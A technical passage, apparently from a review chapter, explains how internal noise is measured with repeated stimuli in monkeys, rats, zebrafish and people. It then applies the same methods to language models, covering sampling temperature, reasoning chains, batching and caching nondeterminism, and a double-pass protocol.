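*Reassessing Choice Probability* (Pletenev, Born and colleagues, 2026) pooled 150 estimates from 59 studies of macaques. More sensitive neurons had higher choice probabilities, and after adjusting for this, values were similar across most tasks and brain areas. They were lower in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and higher for stimuli that can be seen in two ways. Choice probability also depended on how long the stimulus lasted, which is evidence against models in which signals flow only from neurons to the decision.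 Most of the evidence now favours influence in both directions, but choice probability alone cannot show how much each direction contributes.

### Clicks and the source of the noise

Behaviour alone can also help locate internal noise if the experimenter knows exactly when each piece of evidence arrived. In *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making* (2013), Brunton, Botvinick and Brody had 19 rats listen to randomly timed clicks from a speaker on each side and then turn to the side that had produced more. Three people did the same task with headphones, and four did a visual version with flashing bars.

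The model that Brunton and colleagues fitted keeps a running total of right clicks minus left clicks. Noise can be present in the total at the start, come in with each click, or build up in the memory of the total as time passes. Leaving aside the model's other features, the variance of the total after n clicks and T seconds is

$$\text{variance} = v_0 + n\,v_{\text{click}} + T\,v_{\text{memory}}$$

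The clicks come at random times, so trials of the same length contain different numbers of them. The fit can therefore separate noise that grows with the number of clicks from noise that grows with time. The full model also includes a memory that may leak, a limit at which the observer stops accumulating, occasional random answers, and adaptation, which reduces the effect of a click that closely follows another.

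For 13 of the 19 rats and all seven people, the best estimate of memory noise was zero. Nearly all the noise entered with the clicks, with a variance per click of 1.90 for rats, 0.50 for people listening and 0.24 for people watching. The standard deviation for a rat was therefore about 1.4 clicks, more than the value of the click.

Brunton and colleagues checked this by comparing trials with the same number of clicks on each side but different durations. Memory noise should make the longer trials harder, but the rats did better on them. In the model, adaptation accounts for this, because each click has a larger effect when the clicks are further apart.

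"Sensory" noise here includes errors in hearing which side a click came from and errors in adding a correctly heard click to the total, which the model cannot distinguish. The conclusion also depends on the model. If a rat followed a consistent rule that the model lacked, the fit might treat the rule's effects as noise, whereas a double pass would not.

A result about clicks does not apply to every decision. According to *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, the senses are not always the largest source of noise, and noise in the computation itself can matter too. Recording neurons during the task is one way to test where the noise arises. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* fits an accumulator model to rats' choices and neural activity together, so both constrain the estimated running total.

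### Zebrafish

In 2016, Spilioti, Vargesson and Neri published the first estimate of behavioural internal noise in a non-human animal, in *Quantitative assessment of intrinsic noise for visually guided behaviour in zebrafish*. They placed one zebrafish at a time in a small tank between two screens, each showing ten drifting images of fish. The contrast of each image varied at random, which provided the external noise. Zebrafish tend to join a shoal, and they generally swam towards the screen with the higher average contrast. The fish's average position over 30 seconds counted as its choice. After ten trials, the researchers repeated those trials with the same stimuli.

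The main data came from seven fish that the experimenters could tell apart. Only one of the four combinations of signal and noise, with average contrasts of 80 and 20 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, gave usable estimates. In this condition, the answers agreed more often than two independent sets of answers with the same percentage correct would. Estimates of σ for five of the seven fish were in the usable range and clustered within the typical human range of 0.6 to 2. The other two estimates were above 5, and Spilioti and colleagues treated them as failures of the method.

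They also checked that the external noise affected the fish. In another group of nine fish, the median preference for the higher-contrast shoal was 75 percent when all the images on a screen had the same contrast and 65 percent when the contrasts varied.

The similarity to humans is only rough. Most fish contributed about 50 pairs of trials in the usable condition, so the measured agreement has a sampling error of 6 or 7 percentage points. At 75 percent correct, agreement differs by about that much between a σ of 1 and a σ of 2. The usable condition also received far more trials than the others, because pilot tests had suggested it would work best. A reviewer objected that the method should have worked at least as well with a weaker signal and the same noise, but it did not. Spilioti and colleagues replied that fish may not respond to contrast in the way the standard model assumes, and described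 the study as a first exploratory step.

The fish also lost interest during a session, and their preference for the higher-contrast shoal declined. Spilioti and colleagues judged that this had little effect on the estimates, but such changes in an animal's state can look like noise. Manley and Vaziri recorded activity across the brains of zebrafish larvae and found groups of neurons whose activity, seconds before the stimulus appeared, predicted behaviour on single trials. An experimenter who records brain activity could therefore partly predict the variability that a double pass counts as internal noise.

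## Why variation in a deterministic network comes from its input

In a double pass, a deterministic network has an agreement of 1 and a σ of 0, whatever its accuracy. The second pass is useful only for checking that the network is deterministic. A single mismatch shows that it is not, and can come from random sampling of answers or rounding differences between runs.

Every noise sample is therefore effectively frozen, even if it is presented only once. White and Burge had to use half of the 10,000 trials in each experiment for repeats. With a deterministic network, all 10,000 could have used new stimuli.

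### Errors and smooth curves without internal noise

Trials of equal difficulty usually contain different stimuli. For example, an experimenter might add the same faint stripes to 1,000 squares, each with a different pattern of random noise. If a deterministic network is right on 76 percent of them, repeating the test will produce the same 760 right answers and the same 240 wrong ones.

The same reasoning explains the psychometric curve, which plots how often an observer gives one of two answers against the strength of the signal. People's curves rise smoothly, which can look like the work of internal noise. Let s be the signal strength, positive when it favours the first answer and negative when it favours the second. Suppose that a network's logit difference is

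$$\Delta = ks + v$$

where k is a positive constant and v is the contribution of the noise sample. If the experimenter freezes one noise sample and varies only s, the answer flips once, at s = −v/k, and the curve is a step. Another sample has its step somewhere else. The smooth curve is the average of all these steps. If v is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the proportion of first answers is Φ(ks/τ), the same S-shaped curve that the model with internal noise predicts for people. The slope of the curve depends on the total spread of the decision variable at each strength, and gives no clue to whether that spread comes from the stimulus or the observer.

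### An observer with the wrong template

Suppose a screen shows two patches. The left patch is either 1 unit brighter or 1 unit darker than average, and the observer has to say which. The right patch carries no signal. Both patches contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The ideal template ignores the right patch and is correct on Φ(1), or 84 percent, of trials. A second observer has no internal noise and adds the two patches. Its decision variable has the same signal but √2 times the noise, so it is correct on Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent, of trials. The table compares both observers on four stimuli for which "bright" is the correct answer.

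| Noise in left patch | Noise in right patch | Ideal template | Wrong template |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.5 | 1.2, bright | 1.7, bright |
| +0.3 | −1.6 | 1.3, bright | −0.3, dark |
| −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.5, bright | −0.4, dark |
| −1.2 | +0.8 | −0.2, dark | 0.6, bright |

The observer with the wrong template misclassifies the second and third stimuli every time they appear. The ideal observer misclassifies the fourth, because the noise in the left patch outweighs the signal. An error rate of 16 percent is unavoidable in this task, and the wrong template adds 8 percentage points.

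An experimenter who assumed that the observer used the ideal template would attribute the lower score to internal noise of σ = 1, which gives exactly the same psychometric curve. In a double pass, an observer with that much noise would give the same answer both times on about 75 percent of trials, while the deterministic observer would do so on all of them.

### Noisy or just wrong

*Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argued that neuroscientists often make this mistake about people and animals. In many models of perception, the computation is perfect and all errors come from added random noise. Beck and colleagues proposed that most of the variability in complex tasks instead comes from suboptimal inference, in which the brain draws conclusions from its evidence by a fixed but imperfect method.

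Their first example is a politician who receives two approval ratings every week, one from a poll of 900 people and one from a poll of 100. The best estimate gives the polls weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but a politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might simply average them. If true approval stays at 60 percent, the week-to-week standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and about 2.6 for the simple average. The simple average has 2.8 times the variance, even though the politician's arithmetic adds no randomness.

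Beck and colleagues got a more extreme result when they simulated a visual task. Two linear observers judged whether a striped patch tilted 5 degrees one way or the other, with a little noise on every pixel. One observer had the best template for the patch, and the other had a template for stripes half as wide. After the two were scaled to have equal average responses, the second observer's responses had a standard deviation 54 times that of the first's.

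But in this simulation the pixel noise represents noise inside the observer, such as noise in the photoreceptors. The wrong template amplifies it, and a double pass would count all of the amplified variation as internal. Without any noise, each observer would give the same response to every patch with the same tilt. An imperfect but fixed computation makes responses vary only when there is variation for it to amplify, either from inside the observer or from the stimulus.

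Their example of handwritten digits is closer to a deterministic network. An image with N pixels is a point in a space with N dimensions, and the rotations of a 2 form a curved path through that space. Suppose a recognition program approximates the paths for 2s and 3s by straight lines and assigns each image to the nearer line. At some rotations, a 2 lies closer to the line for 3s, so the program misclassifies it even though there is no noise in the image or the calculation. Rotation doesn't change which digit an image shows, but it varies from one image to the next, so the program gets some 2s wrong and others right.

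Beck and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting imperfect computation to matter more than internal noise in the brain. The first is that noise averages out if it is independent from neuron to neuron. They simulated a network that located an object by combining sight and hearing, with output neurons that fired at random. As they added neurons, the effect of the random firing almost disappeared. But when the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, adding neurons could not remove the resulting errors.

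The second reason is that perfect inference is infeasible in most real tasks. Nobody can specify every way a car might look. Even when the rules that produce the evidence are simple, as they are for mixtures of smells, the time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of possible causes. On this view, the brain has to approximate, and harder problems should make its approximations worse.

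Imperfect computation might also account for the decision-stage noise in Shadlen and colleagues' simulations of MT neurons. Beck and colleagues pointed to later evidence that monkeys often stop accumulating information from the stimulus before it ends. Ignoring the rest makes choices less accurate, and Beck and colleagues predicted that a model that also stopped early would not need the extra noise. They did not claim that the brain is noiseless, and they allowed that internal noise may matter as much as imperfect computation in animals with few neurons, such as insects.

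Simulations in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (Stengård and van den Berg, 2019) show why the two causes are easy to confuse. The simulations added four kinds of computational imperfection to an ideal observer of a visual search task. Each kind produced errors in the decision variable that roughly followed a normal distribution, as internal noise is usually assumed to do. The average error was not always zero, so an imperfection could also look like a response bias. A model that assumes perfect inference and leaves the noise level free can therefore fit an imperfect observer well by overestimating the noise. The 30 people who did the real task had a d′ about 18 percent below the optimum. Without repeated stimuli, that shortfall could include random errors of computation as well as systematic ones.

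### What repeated stimuli show about people

Repeated stimuli provide the main evidence against applying the argument to people. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues showed participants sequences of up to 16 tilted patterns, presented as cards, and asked which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Each deck favored a different tilt but contained all tilts, so participants had to combine the whole sequence to choose well. They chose worse than an ideal observer would.

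Most of the participants' loss of accuracy arose while they were interpreting the cards and combining the evidence. When they judged only the last card, they could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart. Sensory noise could explain their errors on whole sequences only if that threshold were about 21 degrees.

In a further experiment, participants unknowingly saw each sequence twice. Someone following a fixed rule, however odd, would have made the same choice both times. Drugowitsch and colleagues calculated that such rules accounted for only 33 percent of the departure from ideal choices with two decks and 37 percent with three. The rest, about two thirds, was random. They identified some of the rules, such as giving more weight to the most recent cards.

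Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found an even smaller fixed part. In their experiment, 65 students chose between two slot machines after seeing four payouts, and later faced exactly the same payouts. About 14 percent of the variability that the average payouts and the model's other factors did not explain was locked to the stimulus, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 29 percent. Wang and Wilson treat this as a lower bound. The remaining 86 percent may include nonrandom effects that do not recur with the stimulus, such as those of earlier games or of where a participant looked. Their fitting method also underestimated the standard deviation of the stimulus-locked part by about a third in simulations.

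These percentages are not comparable with the stimulus-locked share of about half that White and Burge found for natural images. That share includes everything in the decision variable that the stimulus determines. Drugowitsch and colleagues counted only departures from ideal choices, and Wang and Wilson counted only what their model could not explain.

The card and slot-machine tasks are also much simpler than recognising objects, where Beck and colleagues expected imperfect computation to matter most. Going from two decks to three did not noticeably increase the fixed share, but that is a small step in complexity. Internal noise is clearly substantial in people's simple decisions, but its share in complex ones is still an open question. A deterministic network's errors come from stimuli that would mislead even an ideal observer or from its imperfect use of the stimulus.

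A computation can be known to be imperfect without it being clear why. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* points out that it may be impossible to tell from behaviour whether an observer has wrong beliefs about the task, approximates the right calculation, or follows a rule of thumb. With a network, the experimenter can at least examine and alter the calculation itself.

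### Irrelevant detail in place of internal noise

Some theories of decision-making depend on internal noise, which makes them hard to test on a network that has none. One is statistical decision confidence, which defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the observer's decision variable. In its standard model, internal noise changes the decision variable from trial to trial, and the farther the variable is from the criterion, the more likely the choice is to be correct.

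Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used variation in irrelevant image details as a substitute for internal noise. They generated many images with the same signal strength but different irrelevant details, which change the network's logit difference from image to image, much as internal noise changes a person's decision variable when they see the same image again. They tested multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, and most of the results come from a small one, Qwen 2.5 7B.

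The model performed three visual tasks. In the first, it chose which of two patches of random texture had higher contrast, with new texture on every trial. In the second, it chose the larger of two circles, whose positions shifted by up to 6 pixels. In the third, it classified a rounded square as more angular or more round, while the square's size and position varied slightly. Kumaran and colleagues then looked for four signatures that the theory predicts.

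1. The model should choose an answer more often as the stimulus favours it more strongly.
2. The average logit difference should rise steadily with the signed strength of the stimulus.
3. Among stimuli of equal strength, choices with a larger |Δ|, the size of the logit difference regardless of sign, should be correct more often.
4. As the stimulus gets stronger, |Δ| should rise on correct trials and fall on errors. The two lines start together and spread apart, a pattern known as the folded X.

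The fourth prediction is the least obvious. Suppose the decision variable is the signal strength plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With no signal, its average distance from zero is 0.80 for both correct choices and errors. At a signal strength of 2, the average distance is 2.06 for correct choices and 0.37 for errors. A strong signal leads to an error only if the noise pushes the decision variable across zero, and the variable rarely ends up far past it.

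Qwen showed all four signatures in all three tasks. For contrast, |Δ| predicted whether an answer was correct better than stimulus strength did. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one wrong trial, |Δ| was larger on the correct trial 91 percent of the time, while the stimulus was stronger on the correct trial 86 percent of the time. Among trials in the same range of stimulus strengths, each additional unit of |Δ| multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 60 for contrast, 4 for size and 7 for shape. In the contrast task, |Δ| rose by 8.08 per unit of stimulus strength on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors.

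In the size task, Qwen was biased against answering that the lower circle was larger, and gave that answer on only about 12.5 percent of trials when the circles were equal. A constant bias can produce the third and fourth signatures without any irrelevant detail. If the lower circle is slightly larger, the bias outweighs the signal and causes an error with a small |Δ|. If the upper circle is larger by the same amount, the bias and signal add up to a correct answer with a large |Δ|. On the errors, |Δ| shrinks as the size difference grows towards the point where it cancels the bias.

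The contrast and shape results are better evidence, because Qwen's bias for contrast was small and Kumaran and colleagues measured shape relative to the model's own boundary between angular and round. Gemma 3 12B also had a strong bias in the size task, but the third signature held when the researchers retested it relative to that model's own boundary.

The results were similar in other models. Gemma 3 showed the folded X for size and shape, but its |Δ| stayed flat on contrast errors instead of falling. Gemma 4 12B showed the full pattern for contrast and shape, but performed too close to chance on size to be informative. Gemini Flash 3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, also showed the full pattern for contrast. Kumaran and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 90 percent and read the logits there, because the logit difference saturates once the model has stated its answer.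 If a model samples its reasoning at random, part of the variation is internal.

The signatures also appeared in a task without images, in which Qwen judged which of two cities had more inhabitants. It was right on only 62 percent of 50,000 pairs, and the true population ratio predicted its individual choices poorly. But |Δ| predicted correct answers among pairs with similar ratios, and it rose with the ratio on correct trials and fell with it on errors. Pairs with the same ratio still differ in everything the model has learned about the particular cities. Qwen also favoured the first city in each pair, so bias may have contributed to this result too.

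In another experiment, Qwen answered a contrast question and could then withhold the answer. It was instructed to withhold any answer it considered less than 60 percent likely to be right. It withheld 88 percent of its answers. A low |Δ| predicted withholding better than a weak stimulus did. The answers it kept were correct 99.95 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the withheld answers and 92 percent overall. The model therefore ranked its answers well but was far more cautious than the instructions required.

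The full pattern did not appear in more complex visual tasks. Qwen and Gemini viewed computer-generated scenes of simple objects and judged whether two groups contained the same number of objects or whether a certain object was present. Kumaran and colleagues varied the difficulty by blurring the scenes. At a given level of blur, |Δ| still tended to be larger for correct answers. As the scenes became sharper, |Δ| rose on correct trials. On errors it stayed roughly flat, except that it rose slightly when Qwen compared counts.

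Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as evidence against the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer and nobody knows how it should affect the decision variable. That is reasonable, but it means the theory's most distinctive prediction applies only to tasks simple enough for the experimenter to specify the evidence. Even there, the four signatures cannot show whether |Δ| reflects the probability of being correct or just the amount of evidence. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

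### Testing a unit by changing it

Choice probability at a fixed stimulus is undefined in a deterministic network, because the choice never varies. An experimenter could instead calculate it across different stimuli of equal strength, but the result can be badly misleading. Suppose the observer that adds the two patches together has an extra unit that copies the brightness of the right patch but has no connection to the output. When there is no signal, this unit's activity has a correlation of 0.71 with the decision variable, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.83, far higher than the average for the monkeys' MT neurons. The unit's activity correlates with the decision variable only because both depend on the same noise.

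An experimenter can test whether a unit affects Δ by changing the unit's activity while keeping the stimulus the same. Setting the disconnected unit to zero does not change Δ. If a unit does contribute, the change in Δ is the effect of the intervention for that stimulus, and one pair of runs is enough to measure it. Setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state that no real stimulus would produce, so it can be safer to replace the unit's activity with its value for another stimulus.

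### Giving two networks the same noise

Experimenters can also present identical noise to two networks, or to one network before and after an edit. If the networks are deterministic, any difference between their answers is due to the difference between the networks. Some studies of people use the same idea. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* reused the same pre-generated tilts in two conditions, so both provided exactly the same evidence, but participants' internal noise still differed between the conditions.

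Sharing the noise also makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose that an edit lowers a network's accuracy from 76 to 75 percent on 10,000 trials. If each version had received its own random stimuli, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. If both versions receive the same stimuli, and the edit changes whether the response is correct on only 2 percent of them, the standard error is about 0.14 points. The edit's effect on these 10,000 stimuli is known exactly, so the standard error describes only how well the result generalizes to new stimuli.

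Comparing two observers stimulus by stimulus is harder with people, because each one's internal noise hides part of what they have in common. White and Burge corrected for this by dividing the correlation between the observers' decision variables by a term that depends on how consistent each observer was:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two observers, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are each observer's self-correlation across the two passes. If both self-correlations are 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.4 between observers is corrected to 0.8. For deterministic networks both self-correlations are 1, so no correction is needed and the experimenter can calculate the correlation directly from the logit differences. In the two-patch example, the decision variables of the ideal template and the wrong one correlate at 0.71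 among stimuli with the same signal. Their answers differ on the stimuli where the noise in the right patch changed the outcome.

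## When a language model answers the same prompt differently

A language model produces one logit for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A deterministic network produces the same logits whenever it is given the same prompt, but users usually see only the text that the surrounding software generates from those logits, and this text often differs from one run to the next. If that software is counted as part of the observer, this variation is internal noise, and its size and form depend on where it enters.

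### Sampling a single token

The software normally picks each token at random, and the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours tokens with high logits. If there are two possible answers and the first has a logit Δ higher than the second, the software picks the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest logit.

Picking a token this way is equivalent to adding noise to the logits and then taking the highest. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes the general result. For each token i, the software draws an independent random number $G_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and adds $TG_i$ to the logit. The token with the highest total wins, and each token wins with exactly the probability it has under ordinary sampling. With two answers, the first wins if

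$$\Delta + W > 0, \qquad W = T(G_1 - G_2)$$

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The standard deviation of W is $\pi T/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81T.

This is the double-pass model, with Δ as the part that the stimulus determines. In people, researchers have to assume that internal noise is added at the end, and then estimate its size. In token sampling, both the point where noise is added and its size are known. Suppose Δ and T are both 1. The model gives the first answer with probability 0.73, and two independent answers match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 0.61. The table shows the same prompt at other temperatures.

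| Temperature | Standard deviation of the noise | Probability of first answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

If Δ also has a standard deviation of 1.81 across stimuli, a temperature of 1 gives σ = 1. For normally distributed Δ centred on zero, the agreement is 0.68. The formula for Gaussian noise gives 0.67, so the heavier tails make little difference.

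The same temperature can affect two models very differently. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a multiple-choice general-knowledge test ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions answered consistently fell from 79 to 50 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 98 to 94 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. Since the noise depends only on the temperature, the larger model's top logits were presumably further apart.

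Temperature can also change the source of the variation in benchmark scores without much changing the total. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on a test of reasoning about computer code. The total variance in the score difference was similar at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from differences between repeated answers to the same question at 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

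Reading the logits avoids sampling noise. One forward pass gives the exact probability of 0.73, whereas estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes almost 2,000 sampled answers. Xue and colleagues used the logit difference this way in their letter-counting study.

The experimenter can also freeze the sampling noise, which no experiment can do with a person's internal noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) keep the Gumbel values from one run and reuse them after changing the input. If an edit to the prompt raises Δ from 1 to 1.2 at a temperature of 1, the answers before and after the edit differ 38 percent of the time with fresh noise, mostly by chance. With the same noise, they differ only 4 percent of the time, and every difference is due to the edit.

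### Sampled reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early random choice can change everything that follows, including the logits for the answer. Write c for a reasoning text and a for an answer. The probability of the answer is then

$$p(a) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(a \mid c)$$

where the sum runs over all the texts the model might write. Nobody can list them all, and the noise they cause has no known distribution.

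Suppose that a model writes one of two texts before answering. The first has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a Δ of 3, and the second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a Δ of −1. Even if the software then always takes the higher logit, two runs give the same answer only 52 percent of the time. Δ measured after a single text is still noisy, because it depends on which text the model wrote. To find the overall probability of the first answer, the experimenter has to average the probabilities over the texts rather than average Δ. At a temperature of 1, the correct probability is 0.68, while the average Δ of 1.4 corresponds to 0.80.

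Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how far the text determines the answer by giving seven models each other's reasoning. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On one set of questions, the source of the text explained over 99 percent of the variance in accuracy across the combinations of text and model. It explained 4 percent when the models received only the first half of the text, and 65 percent when they received the first nine tenths. These percentages don't measure the noise in single answers, but they suggest that logits read after the complete text mostly reflect its stated conclusion, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' decision to cut off Gemini's reasoning at 90 percent.

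Researchers can find out when a run settles on an answer by keeping the beginning of a reasoning text and sampling many continuations. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single text is not enough to explain a model's decision, and use resampling to measure what a part of the text contributes. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, resample at successive points to track the probability of every answer. In one of their examples, 12 is the most probable answer at first, but 18 later overtakes it. They also sort errors into four kinds. In three of them, the correct answer is not the most probable at the end of the reasoning. It either never led, led only at first, or took the lead along the way and then lost it. In the fourth, called a stochastic miss, the correct answer is the most probable at the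 end, but the model happens to give a different one.

Responses seem to be noisier when the reasoning is longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled at least 30 responses per question and calculated how much of a model's error came from inconsistency between them rather than from consistent mistakes. This share was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions may have been harder, so the researchers also split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer responses were less consistent with one another but about as accurate. In the multiple-choice tests, however, each sample also had different worked examples in its prompt, so some of the inconsistency there was a response to different input and would not count as internal noise in a double pass.

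*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran three reasoning models ten times at each of several effort settings and found that more effort raised the cost without reducing the variation between runs.

### Rounding, batches and caches

At a temperature of zero, the model makes no random draw, yet the text may still change. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A network's logits depend on many long sums, which graphics processors split into parts.

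Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the differences mainly to batching. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits the sums, so a user's logits can depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause, since a typical forward pass gives identical results if the whole calculation, batch included, is repeated. A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one input is the same whatever else is in the batch.

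He requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 completions were the same. This software is slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a set of requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

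Rounding changes logits very little. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the gap between a small model's two highest logits when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the change in the gap had a standard deviation of 0.084, about 1/22 that of the sampling noise at a temperature of 1. The top token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions with bfloat16 and at none with 32-bit numbers. In a test with another 16-bit format, all 62 changes in the top token occurred where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart.

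*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over 50 runs in which other prompts shared the batch. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers whose logits differ by Δ, a small change in Δ changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. If Δ rises by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991.

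The pattern was similar across four models and four types of processor. Fu and colleagues found that larger batches increased the variation, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect of batch size. This may be because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of a fixed length, while Fu and colleagues filled their batches with randomly chosen questions.

A rare token change matters more in a long text because everything after it can change too. Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for three models running in bfloat16 in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. The first generated token differed between the two runs for 2.1 percent of prompts, and by the twentieth token the runs differed for 25 percent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small early rounding differences can lead to different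 chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

A model's answers can still vary when the server processes one request at a time. Servers often cache intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this caching on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. Without caching, a second run reproduced every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. Turning caching on changed what the model did in 36 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the configuration. Restoring the cache to the same state before each run made the cached results repeat exactly too, so the cache was in effect an unrecorded input.

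A model can word its response differently and still reach the same decision. In the same study, caching changed the text of 45 percent of a model's answers to 500 arithmetic problems but changed whether the answer was correct in only 12 cases. The model got 453 right without caching and 459 with it.

Noise can also arise in the middle of a network if the experimenter leaves dropout on after training. Each forward pass then switches off a different random set of units, so Δ itself varies. The experimenter can measure this noise by repeating the forward pass, freeze it by switching off the same units each time, or remove it by turning dropout off.

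### A double pass on a language model

The experimenter first has to decide what counts as the observer. If the observer is the network up to its logits, a second pass only checks that the network is deterministic. If it is the model together with its sampled reasoning, each pass has to generate the reasoning from scratch.

1. Store the exact tokens the model receives, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and results from tools. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the random seed cannot stop a web page or database from changing, so the experimenter should replay recorded results.
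2. Fix the model version, number format, software, hardware, sampling settings and the rule that extracts an answer from the text. Turn off dropout. Use batch-invariant software or process prompts one at a time, and either turn off caching between requests or reset the cache before each pass.
3. Run all prompts twice at a temperature of zero and compare both the tokens and their probabilities. Any mismatch means that something still varies. On a commercial service, where the experimenter cannot control the batches, the mismatches give a baseline for noise other than sampling.
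4. Run the passes at the temperature of interest with new random numbers each time. Reusing the seed can freeze the sampling noise and make the model look perfectly consistent.

Two passes over many prompts are enough to estimate average agreement. With 1,000 independent prompts and 80 percent agreement, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Describing how a model answers a single prompt requires more passes. Hägele and colleagues found 30 samples per question sufficient for stable estimates, but their main measure pools many questions. If a model gives one answer to a particular prompt 70 percent of the time, 30 samples still leave a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

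With K repeats of a prompt, the experimenter should count how many pairs of answers match. If $n_a$ is the number of times answer a appears,

$$A = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

Seven answers of one kind and three of another give an agreement of 0.53. Adding the squares of the observed shares would give 0.58, which is too high on average because it also counts each answer as agreeing with itself. The experimenter then averages A over prompts and resamples whole prompts to get a confidence interval, since repeats of the same prompt are not independent evidence about new prompts. Responses without a usable answer should form their own category, because dropping them can make the model look more consistent.

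Agreement needs to be measured on individual prompts, because total scores can hide changed answers. Khatri trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity and changed the batch size or number format. The change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because some verdicts became correct while others became wrong. Total scores also give a less precise estimate of noise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the runs' total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on individual questions.

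The report should include accuracy and how often the model gave each answer, because a bias towards one answer raises agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

For a model that answers yes 90 percent of the time, $A_{\text{chance}}$ is 0.82, so an agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of only 0.5. In a task with two answers, the experimenter can also fit σ. For sampled reasoning, σ is only a summary, because the noise may not be normal or independent of the stimulus.

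The report should also state the temperature, number format, batch size and prompt length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found one model to be perfectly batch-invariant with 512-token texts, but with 384-token texts and a batch of 16, the gap between its top two logits changed at 54 percent of positions.

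## How a classification image is computed and what it estimates

A classification image estimates how strongly each pixel influences an observer's decision. For an observer who looks for faint stripes in noisy grey squares, the experimenter computes the classification image in five steps.

1. Take the stored noise from each trial, without the stripes.
2. Sort the noise samples into four groups: "no" to a blank square, "yes" to a blank square, "no" to a striped square and "yes" to a striped square.
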